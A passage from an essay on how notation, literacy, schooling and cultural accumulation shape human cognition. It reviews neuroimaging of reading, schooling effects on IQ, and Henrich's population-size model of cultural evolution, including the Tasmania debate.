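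AI assistants now write much of this code. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) runs to 1,945,081 lines and treats line-by-line human inspection as unrealistic. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but people still check that the definitions and the theorem express the intended mathematics, which the kernel cannot do. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers.

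For this reason, *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reviews statements and checks proofs in separate stages. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the authors reviewed the statements themselves. People may not keep even this task for long, since *LeanMarathon* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to compare each formal statement with the original theorem.

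### Whether good notation makes hard thought easy

Ordinary schoolchildren can do sums on paper that few adults could do in their heads, so notation brings some hard tasks within almost everyone's reach. But they first have to learn the digits, the times table and the procedure. The mental abacus takes even longer to learn, and after three years of lessons some students still benefited more than others. Whole societies can also be slow to adopt a new notation. According to ThatsMaths, Arabic numerals became dominant only in the 16th century.

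Using a notation also takes less understanding than inventing one. Larkin and Simon's pulley solver applies the rule that a rope over a frictionless pulley has the same tension on both sides. Someone had to derive that rule from the laws of motion, but a student can use it without repeating the derivation. The same is true of the physicist's force diagrams, whose designers had to know which forces to group together. This supports the origin claim for users. Existing notations and diagrams help less with a new kind of problem, for which nobody yet knows what to group.

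A notation that makes one operation easy can make another hard. If people wrote every number as a product of primes, 68 would be 2 × 2 × 17, and multiplying it by the prime 47 would only mean appending 47 to the list. But adding 1 to the result gives 3,197, which is 23 × 139, and the old factors don't show what the new ones are. Decimal digits make adding 1 trivial, but a reader who sees only 3,196 has to search to find that 47 divides it. Computers can do that search quickly for small numbers, but no known notation makes both addition and factoring easy for large ones.

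## What literacy and schooling do to brains and test scores

Numerals and diagrams help only people who have learned to read them. People keep that skill when the page is gone, whereas a shopping list helps only while they have it. Literacy and schooling are therefore the most likely way for culture to improve brains as well as tools. If they greatly increased basic capacities such as working memory, the limits of a single brain would be less fixed than they seem.

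### How the visual cortex adapts to words

Writing is about 5,000 years old. In *Let's face it*, Ventura (2014) considers this too short a time for the brain to have evolved a system devoted to recognising words. A child who learns to read has to use systems that evolved for other purposes, a process the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call neuronal recycling.

The brain processes an image in stages, with early visual areas responding to simple features and later areas responding to whole objects. The later areas have separate patches for faces, places and other categories. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on Brain Functioning and Cognition* explains that these areas respond to an object in much the same way when it turns or comes closer. This helps readers recognize a letter at any size, but it also makes it harder to tell b from d, which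 are mirror images that beginners often confuse.

Learning to read tunes the visual word form area, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, to written words. The region is in nearly the same place in readers of every writing system. According to Ventura, it develops there because the tissue favours fine detail at the centre of gaze, tolerates changes in a shape's appearance, and has direct connections to language areas.

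For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults without attending school, and 31 had gone to school as children. Participants looked at words, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards or listened to speech while the scanner measured blood oxygen, which indicates how active each part of the brain is.

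The better people read, the more strongly their word area responded to letters, and reading speed accounted for almost half of the variation in this response between participants. In readers, written sentences also activated nearly the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language. One area that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. Literate people's earliest visual area also responded more to horizontal checkerboards, perhaps because readers of the Roman alphabet practise looking along horizontal lines.

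Nearly all these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so they don't depend on childhood schooling. The late learners in Brazil read slowly and used a wider set of areas in both hemispheres than schooled readers did. But the study compared different people at one time, so it could not measure changes in anyone's brain.

*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) followed ten French children through their first year of school. Each child had six brain scans, about two months apart, and eight children returned for a seventh a year later. During the scans, the children looked for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, objects, faces, bodies and houses, a task that required no reading.

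At the first scan, none of the children could read more than seven words in a minute. During the first term, their knowledge of letter sounds and their reading speed rose sharply, and spots that responded specifically to words appeared in the usual location. Before the children could read, those spots had responded weakly to tools, and they kept that preference while gaining a stronger response to words. The study included only ten children, chosen partly for their ability to lie still, but scanning each child repeatedly avoids the blurring that comes from averaging different brains.

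A training experiment could give stronger evidence that reading causes such changes. For *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) spent six months teaching Hindi-speaking villagers in northern India to read. Activity in the villagers' visual cortex became more closely synchronised with activity in deeper visual structures, while a group without lessons showed no such change. The result is weak evidence, however. The final analysis included only 21 of the 28 people who started the lessons and 9 of the 23 in the comparison group. The comparison group also had no other training, so practice with any intricate symbols might have had the same effect. There appears to be no independent replication.

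### Whether words take space from faces

If reading reuses cortex that had another function, it might weaken that function. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes this competition for cortex as the core of the recycling hypothesis, in which cortex that would otherwise specialise in faces or objects becomes tuned to words.

Dehaene and colleagues found some evidence that learning to read weakens the response to faces in the brain's word area. Their ten illiterate participants responded more strongly to faces there than eleven literate people from similar backgrounds did. Near the word area, the peak response to faces was no weaker in good readers, but the response in the cortex around that peak was weaker. Across all 63 participants, the evidence for a decline at the word area was weak. The decline was clearest in people who had gone to school as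 children, when the visual cortex is more malleable.

The study of six-year-olds found no such loss. Responses to words developed in cortex that had been only weakly specialised, and the established face responses stayed in place. As the children's reading improved, their response to faces grew in the right hemisphere. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the recycling hypothesis to fit these findings.

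*Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared adults in northern India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Literacy strengthened early visual responses to images other than text and did not reduce their extent. *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2019) reports that the study had more than ninety participants and that readers' responses to letters and faces were more alike than non-readers'. Falk Huettig, one of the study's leaders, described the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours.

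The evidence now favours the view that reading shares cortex with face processing rather than displacing it. The clearest sign that reading weakens the brain's response to faces comes from a comparison of 21 people, and a weaker response in one area wouldn't prove that readers are worse at recognising faces. So a shortage of cortex doesn't seem to be why reading is slow to learn.

### Literacy without school

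Some scholars have argued that literacy changes how people think, as well as what they can look up. Huettig and Mishra (2014) cite Walter Ong's claim that writing turns spoken language into an object of reflection. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had gathered evidence for a similar view in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, when the government was opening schools and forming collective farms there.

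Luria asked people to pick the odd one out from a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log. Many illiterate farmers refused to remove the log, because the tools were useless without it. He also told them that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, and asked what colour the bears there are. Some answered that they had never been there and could not say. People with a little education usually grouped the tools together and said the bears were white. Luria concluded that the new way of life had changed the basic form of people's reasoning. But his literate participants had also gone to classes and often worked on collective farms, so he could not tell whether literacy, classes or collective work made the difference.

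The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom could read but had never attended a Western-style school, and reported the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, in which each sign stands for a syllable. People learned it from friends or relatives and used it mostly for letters and records. Some Vai people learned to read Arabic through religious study, and others learned English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled readers with schooled people and with people who could not read.

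Literacy in Vai did not improve sorting, memory or logical reasoning across the board. Schooling helped on some of these tasks, most consistently when people had to explain their answers. Readers of Vai did better on tasks that resembled what they did with the script. They explained a board game more clearly to someone who had never seen it, which is similar to writing a letter to someone far away. They were also better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time. The Vai script puts no spaces between words, so its readers constantly practise joining syllables into words. People who had memorised the Qur'an in Arabic were better at recalling a growing list in order.

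In the brain scans, the response of the word area depends on whether someone can read, regardless of whether they went to school. In the Vai study, performance on puzzles like Luria's depends more on school, where children practise answering questions about things they haven't experienced. The Vai script had few of the uses that writing has in a society with many books, so the study can't settle how a large written literature affects its readers.

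### How much a school year adds to an IQ score

People with more schooling have higher IQ scores, but partly because children with higher scores stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that try to remove this effect. Their meta-analysis covers 142 estimates from 42 datasets, with more than 600,000 participants. An extra year of education raised scores by an average of 3.4 IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The average hides large differences between three kinds of study:

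| Design | Who is compared | Average age at the final test | IQ points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test score | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People just before and just after a rise in compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| School-entry cutoff | Children of nearly the same age in neighbouring school years | 10 | 5.2 |

The first design compares people who had the same test score at about age 12, to see whether those who then got more education scored higher decades later. Its weakness is that one early test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose two children both score 110, but over many tests one would average 106 and the other 114. The second is more likely to go to university. If only the second goes, and both score at their usual level in middle age, university will seem to have added eight points even if it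 added nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence in longitudinal data* found that allowing for such errors shrinks the estimated benefit of higher education.

Policy changes avoid this problem because individuals don't choose them. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with districts making the change at different times. Brinch and Galloway compared the scores of more than 100,000 young men at the start of their military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling. Such studies measure the benefit only for people who would otherwise have left school early, because the law gives no extra schooling to those who would have stayed anyway.

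The third design uses the birthday cutoff for starting school. Two children born a few days apart, on either side of the cutoff, can be a full year apart in school. Researchers measure how scores rise with age within each grade, extend that trend across the cutoff, and attribute any additional jump to schooling. Cahan and Cohen applied this method to more than 12,000 Israeli children in 1989 and found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. The method depends on the age trend continuing past the cutoff, which is hard to check.

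The cutoff studies probably give the largest estimates because they test children soon after the lessons, often on what the lessons covered. Children gained 6.2 points on tests of school subjects, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed these gains into adulthood. In the earlier-test design, the estimated benefit fell from 2.2 points per year of education among 18-year-olds to 0.5 among 83-year-olds. But the policy studies showed no such decline, so age alone can't explain all the differences.

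Multiplying 3.4 points by twelve years of school would give a gain of 41 points, but nobody has shown that the gains add up in this way. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect later years to add less than earlier ones, and they found no rigorous study of the question.

*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used the cutoff method on 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school raised scores on crystallised intelligence (vocabulary and other acquired knowledge) by 0.22 standard deviations, or 3.3 points on the IQ scale. It raised scores on working memory and fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) by 0.14 standard deviations each, or 2.1 points.

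They also asked whether school narrows or widens existing gaps. For each child, they had a measure of family income, parental education and neighbourhood, and a polygenic score, which combines many genetic variants each weakly associated with cognitive performance. Both measures predicted test scores, but neither noticeably changed how much a child gained from a year of school. The study could not rule out a difference in yearly gains of 0.02 standard deviations, which might become important over a whole childhood.

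### General ability or particular skills

A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*, or general intelligence. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020), *g* accounts for about half of the variation in each broad ability. If schooling raised *g*, that would suggest a better all-purpose brain, while gains in separate skills would be closer to a set of learned techniques.

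A rise in average IQ scores doesn't show whether schooling improves general intelligence (*g*) or only particular skills. If an IQ test has ten parts and school raises scores on two of them by 15 points each, the average rises by three points even though the other eight scores stay the same. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which had happened, because nearly all the studies they analysed reported individual tests rather than *g*. They did find gains in fluid as well as crystallised abilities, so schooling does more than teach vocabulary and facts. They knew of no study that had tested whether IQ points gained through schooling bring the advantages in work and health that usually accompany a high IQ.

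Judd and colleagues calculated a *g* score from their tests and found that a year of school raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. This is the better evidence for a general gain, but a *g* score is a weighted combination of the test results, so separate improvements in several skills would raise it too.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data on 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about age 70. A statistical model in which education raised particular scores directly fitted the data better than one in which it raised general cognitive ability, or *g*, which then raised every score. Because these people had chosen or inherited different amounts of education, they may also have differed in ways the age-11 test didn't capture, which is a weakness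 of all studies that rely on an earlier test. On present evidence, schooling improves a broad range of skills but may not improve any general ability that they share.

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade through most of the 20th century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, a score that was once average would be a standard deviation below average 50 years later. Genes cannot change that quickly across a population, so something in people's surroundings must have raised the scores. Longer schooling is one possible cause, along with better nutrition and medical care.

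*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the gains in IQ scores tended to be larger on tests that depend less on *g*. It compares this to a decathlete who trains for one event and raises their total score by becoming more specialised rather than more athletic. Since the 1980s the gains have slowed, and scores have stalled or fallen in several countries, including Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Cultural knowledge kept growing during that time, so its growth doesn't guarantee rising scores.

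Their own data come from 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers recruited between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on most tests but fell on verbal analogies. The specialisation account predicts that correlations between tests should weaken, but they did not. An earlier study of the general Austrian population had found that they weakened. The new sample includes only applicants who passed a demanding selection, and their verbal arithmetic scores rose 24 points per decade, far too fast for a whole population. Changes in who applied or whom the military accepted could easily have affected the results.

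### Britain's extra school year

In September 1972, England, Scotland and Wales raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. The rule applied to everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. People born a few days earlier could still leave at 15, so researchers can compare the two groups decades later. UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, includes many people from both groups.

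Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, used the brain scans that volunteers had in later life. They compared the thickness and surface area of the cortex, total brain volume, the condition of the connecting fibres and several other measures, as well as dozens of individual regions. None jumped at the cutoff date. In a second analysis, they compared about 130 people born in August 1957 with about 100 born in September. The data were 12 to 18 times more likely if the additional education had no effect than under the alternative they had specified.

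Those numbers make the study look more conclusive than it is. Most teenagers were already staying at school past 15, and Judd and Kievit estimate that the reform changed the schooling of only about 10% of people in their sample. If the extra year had altered a brain measure by half a standard deviation in those people, the average for everyone born in September would have shifted by only 0.05 standard deviations. A comparison of 230 people could not detect a shift that small, so the results rule out only a dramatic change, not a moderate one.

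In the same sample, people with more education did have a larger cortical surface. Judd and Kievit found the same association in eight other groups of volunteers. Since the reform produced no visible jump, the association may exist because people with larger brains stay in school longer, or because family circumstances affect both brain size and schooling.

These results are consistent with the scans of new readers. Dehaene's team measured which parts of the brain respond to words, while Judd and Kievit measured the brain's size and structure. Learning can change the connections between neurons in ways too small for an ordinary scan to show. One more year of school at 15 is also a much smaller change than learning to read.

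Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, studied the same reform using medical records. Among people born before the cutoff, 0.49% had a dementia diagnosis by December 2022, when the oldest people affected by the reform were 65. The rate was 0.20 percentage points lower for people born just after the cutoff. Among people who left school by 18, they estimate that each extra year of schooling reduced diagnoses by 0.88 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 1.76. The central estimate is larger than that group's starting rate of 0.61%. They consider the direction of the effect credible but its size very uncertain. The reduction appeared larger among people with a high genetic risk, but that difference could be due to chance.

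Schooling could delay a dementia diagnosis without slowing the ageing of the brain. Lövdén and colleagues conclude that education raises people's abilities in early adulthood but has almost no effect on how quickly they decline later. Suppose doctors diagnose dementia when ability falls to 70 on some scale, and two people each lose one point a year from age 60. Someone who starts at 85 is diagnosed at 75, and someone who starts at 88 is diagnosed three years later, although both decline at the same speed. The reform also raised qualifications and incomes, so better health or easier jobs may explain part of the fall.

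### The limits that remain

The working-memory gain in Judd and colleagues' study most directly challenges the idea of a fixed limit. Adults can hold three to five chunks at once, and even if one standard deviation were a whole chunk, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would be about a seventh of a chunk. The study also used only one working-memory task. Children may have learned to group the material better, which would raise their scores without increasing the number of chunks they can hold.

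Processing speed seems to respond even less. In a 2013 study of older adults, Ritchie and other colleagues found that more educated people had higher IQ scores but were no faster on processing-speed measures such as reaction time. The number of neurons probably doesn't change either. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a study in which researchers counted neurons in the region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. They found no difference between men who had completed at most four years of school and men who had completed at least eight.

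Schooling gives people a visual system tuned to words, a large store of knowledge and better methods for many kinds of problem. This supports the origin claim, since nobody develops these abilities without learning from other people or from what other people have made. It supports the bottleneck claim much less, because educated people still have a small working memory and think at much the same speed.

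Schooling also takes time, and a growing culture doesn't shorten it, because each new class has to start from the beginning. The French six-year-olds inherited an alphabet thousands of years old, yet they could read only 33 words a minute from a list after one year of lessons, and 59 after two.

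## How populations build knowledge that no individual could invent

The French six-year-olds learned an alphabet that many generations of writers had inherited and passed on, sometimes with changes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people acquired in a similar way most of the skills that let them live almost everywhere on Earth. According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), he attributes human success to the technology and social arrangements that culture has accumulated rather than to individual intelligence. In a later chapter, Henrich warns against explaining human uniqueness by a single attribute such as language, tools or rationality, because cultural and genetic evolution produced all of them. His work is probably the most developed case for the origin claim.

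### An arrow in fourteen steps

The Ona and Yahgan, hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, hunted with bone-tipped arrows. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that making one arrow took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools had no other use. The maker had to straighten gnarled wood, carve a barbed head from bone and attach feathers, and small errors could greatly affect how the arrow performed.

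Suppose there are three plausible ways to do each of the 14 steps. Someone with no arrow to copy would face 3<sup>14</sup>, or about 4.8 million, possible procedures. Someone who inherits a working procedure can change one step at a time, which leaves 28 alternatives to try. That person has to notice whether the new arrow flies better, but doesn't have to know why. If others copy the better arrow, the next generation starts from there.

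The three options are hypothetical. The shortcut works only if the steps are fairly independent. If a heavier shaft needs longer feathers, for example, changing only one of them may make the arrow worse.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that populations build up techniques that nobody could recreate in a lifetime and that people can use without understanding them. They point to explorers who died in unfamiliar places because they lacked the accumulated know-how to live there. This is good evidence that an ordinary human brain is not enough by itself to survive in such places.

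### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society a collective brain. They argue that an innovation doesn't require a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't require a particular neuron. New techniques come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. How often they appear depends on how many people are in contact, how varied their ideas and practices are, and how much of a skill or idea survives when one person learns it from another (transmission fidelity).

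More of each is not always better. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, describe a cost for every benefit:

| Factor | How it helps innovation | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people and their connections | Gives learners more people to copy and lets more ideas meet | Makes coordination harder and encourages conformity |
| Transmission fidelity | Preserves more of what earlier people worked out | Can make people more alike, leaving fewer ideas to combine |
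| Variety | Supplies more ideas to combine | Makes it harder to communicate and agree on goals |

They also discuss a model by Alex Mesoudi in which knowledge becomes harder to learn as it accumulates. Their example is mathematics, where students who don't take a PhD typically learn nothing developed after 1900. In Mesoudi's model, a growing population therefore gains less and less complexity.

### How many learners a skill needs

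Henrich's 2004 model shows why the number of learners could matter even if everyone has the same mental abilities. Suppose people differ in how well they make arrows, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best arrow maker. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through luck or a useful mistake.

When learners copy an expert, their most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to imitate. A second quantity, β, measures how widely their results spread, and it is large when people who watch the same expert come away with very different ideas of what to do.

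Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of exceptionally good performers. On this curve, the average is 0.577β above the most common value. The best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives:

Expert's lead over the average = β ln N

Average loss in copying = α − 0.577β

Change in average skill per generation = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

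Average skill stays constant when the expert's lead equals the copying loss. Setting the change to zero gives the population at which this happens:

N* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>

For a skill with α/β = 7, N* is about 616. The best of 616 people has a lead of 6.42β, and copying loses 6.42β, so the next generation is as good as the last. For a harder skill with α/β = 9, N* is about 4,550. Below these numbers, each generation is less skilled than the one before. The table gives the change per generation as a multiple of β:

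| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 million | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 8 billion | +16.4 | +14.4 |

If a population shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps getting better at the easier skill but gradually loses the harder one. N is the number of people who learn from the same pool of people, so a small village in regular contact with its neighbours can have a large N.

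### What more people add

Doubling the number of learners always adds 0.69β to the change per generation, so growing from four billion to eight billion brings the same benefit as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. A thousand learners can sustain skills with α/β up to about 7.5, and eight billion can sustain skills with α/β up to about 23.4, so by this measure a population eight million times larger can maintain skills only about three times as hard.

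Better learning has no such diminishing return in the equation. Reducing α by an amount equal to β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7, which for eight billion learners would mean adding about 14 billion. Henrich notes that α and β depend on both the skill and how human minds learn. Better teaching could reduce α, and so could a brain that learned more accurately from the same demonstration. His model therefore doesn't support the idea that individual brains stop mattering once a population is large.

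The benefit of a larger population may be even smaller, because it depends on the long tail of the Gumbel curve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced that curve with the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve on which extreme talent is rarer. In his model, small populations still lost skills, but changes in size mattered less once a population was large. With the same overall spread of skill, growth from a thousand people to a million raises the best person's expected lead by 6.9β on the Gumbel curve but only about 2.1β on the normal one. Nobody has established which curve fits real skills such as arrow-making.

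Vaesen also pointed out that assuming everyone copies the best person makes the explanation of loss more convincing and the explanation of progress less so. If a population loses a skill even under this assumption, it will surely lose it when people choose less well. But the assumption exaggerates how much a growing population gains, since most people in a large country will never find or watch its best arrow-maker.

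### The case of Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the technology of Aboriginal Tasmanians. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumes that men and women learned different skills and excludes children, which leaves about 1,000 learners for a given skill, or 800 if the oldest people are also excluded.

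Europeans recorded only about 24 kinds of Tasmanian tools. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. At a Tasmanian site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, while stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer. Henrich's model predicts this combination, in which an isolated population loses difficult skills while improving at easier ones.

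Some archaeologists argued instead that Tasmanians gave up things that were not worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replied that Tierra del Fuego is colder and its people ate similar foods, but they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off tropical northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt's comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools. This suggests that isolation matters as well as climate, though two island populations are a small sample.

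The evidence that Tasmanians lost complex technology is weaker than this account suggests. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made these points by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface, which is easier than several things Tasmanians still did later. According to Vaesen and colleagues, these included weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre, and performing a large repertoire of songs and dances. They also list seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along while swimming.

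Even the loss of fishing is uncertain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but the archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that if Tasmanians never fished, that would be just as puzzling. His model can explain why a small population fails to develop a difficult skill, but that would not be a decline. Likewise, boomerangs and spear-throwers count as losses only if Tasmanians once had them.

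*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to the critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argues that little in the theory depends on it. Tasmania is therefore better treated as an illustration of the model than as proof of it. The general argument depends on how people learn and on whether larger populations elsewhere have richer technology.

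### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues object that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied only its best performers. In their simulations, population size had no link to skill when children copied only their parents or when people copied the most common behaviour. Random copying produced a link only within a certain range of population sizes. They also note that skill depends on practice, so a population without gifted teachers could compensate by practising longer.

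Henrich had already considered a mixture in which learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. His equation for this case is:

Change in average skill per generation = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

The change is slower, but N* stays the same. Henrich and colleagues concluded that even a small amount of copying from the best is enough for population size to matter.

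This equation implies that children copy their parents without any average loss. If they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, the threshold becomes:

N* = e<sup>(α/β − 0.577)/p</sup>

For the easier skill, copying the best person only half the time would then raise the threshold from 616 people to about 380,000. The threshold could therefore depend heavily on how often people learn from experts and how much they lose when they learn from parents.

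Studies of small societies suggest that people learn both from their parents and from others. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, mostly say they learned their skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Robert Aunger found that foragers and farmers in the Congo Basin learned food taboos from their parents and later changed them under the influence of people outside the family. Henrich and colleagues argue that people typically learn the basics at home and then copy someone else if that person is clearly better. This is a weaker assumption than everyone copying the best person. They also cite several other models with weaker assumptions in which population size still matters, but they don't claim that it matters under all conditions.

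### What counts as complex

The debate also depends on what makes a technology complex. In Henrich's model, a skill is complex if it is hard to copy accurately. Oswalt counted the distinct parts of tools. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, focused on how strongly the parts depend on one another.

Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, built a simulation around Simon's idea. They represented a skill as a string of ones and zeros. Each digit stood for one way of doing a step, and the value of a step could depend on how the learner did others. Learners were more likely to choose good teachers but did not always find the best one. After 100 generations, populations of 500 reliably accumulated more skill than populations of 10 when the steps were fairly independent and copying errors were rare. When many steps depended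 on one another, the large populations lost this consistent advantage, because a single copying error could spoil several steps at once and good techniques often failed to survive into the next generation.

Henrich and colleagues replied that the population effect returned when every learner copied the best teacher. They also objected that, in the most interdependent cases, a small error makes the result almost random, so no population could maintain such a technology for long. Their second objection is reasonable for the extreme cases, but the simulation still shows that the size of the population effect depends on the kind of skill. Real tools often have some parts that people can improve separately and others that have to match. For example, a bow with a slightly worse grip still shoots, but a group that forgets how to make bowstrings can't use its arrows.

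### Evidence from real societies

If Henrich is right, larger societies should tend to have more tools and more complicated ones. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues tested this in 40 farming and herding societies in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). From ethnographic records, they counted the tools each society used to obtain and process food, and the distinct parts of those tools. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. The relationship remained when they allowed for rainfall and temperature, which they used to estimate the risk of food shortages.

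Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found a similar link between population size and fishing tools in ten societies in Oceania. But an earlier study by Collard's team found no effect of population size among 20 hunter-gatherer groups, whose toolkits varied with the risk of food shortages. In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two of them supported an effect of population size.

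Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, although the effect depends on how many people exchange information. Hunter-gatherer groups often have close contact with their neighbours, so a group of 500 may learn from thousands of people. However, Collard and colleagues had used the same kind of population estimates for farmers and still found a strong relationship. They suggest that farmers may differ from foragers, that foragers may share information more freely, or that population size starts to matter only above a threshold. Many of the farming groups were much larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group, which had about 12,000 people. Because Henrich's equation uses the logarithm of N, the effect should also be easier to detect across such a wide range of sizes.

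A correlation can't show that larger populations cause richer technology. Better farming tools feed more people, so technology can also increase population. Larger societies also usually have more specialists, and Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide how large each group is. Henrich and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues showed people how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely than larger ones to lose the ability to make the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues also found that larger groups developed better skills and that smaller groups were more likely to lose them. Participants in these experiments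 could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. Other experiments have had different results. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with paper planes in which smaller populations improved the most.

The experiments show that Henrich's mechanism can work among real people, but they used small groups and short tasks. Together with the data from farmers, they make it likely that having more people to learn from often helps a population maintain difficult skills. They don't show how large the effect was in prehistory, or that population size usually matters more than climate and food supply.

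### What this means for the origin claim

The origin claim is about both culture and the brain. The part about culture is well supported, however the dispute over population size is resolved. Even if population size had no effect in Tasmania, an Ona hunter would still have inherited the 14 steps instead of inventing them.

The claim that little human capability comes from the individual brain has much less support. Like the comparison between ancient and modern people, Henrich's model holds mental ability constant, so it can't measure how much that ability contributes. He speculates, without testing the idea directly, that population size and social contact rather than mental ability might explain why modern humans had better technology than Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large.

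Human brains tripled in size over the last few million years, and Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the main advantage of this growth was the ability to acquire, store and use more knowledge. In their simulations, cumulative culture developed only under narrow conditions, including accurate learning from others and ancestors who were already good at learning on their own. Without such ancestors, there would have been little worth copying.

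## What a culture still needs from the minds that carry it

Other animals learn from one another too, but none has developed anything as complex as the Ona's fourteen-step arrow. MacLean (2016) separates what cumulative culture has done for human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Henrich's work on population size deals mainly with what culture can do once people can learn from one another. Researchers can investigate what kind of brain that learning requires by giving different species the same things to learn.

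### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six concerned other individuals. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for both groups of tasks and for a few single tasks:

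| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
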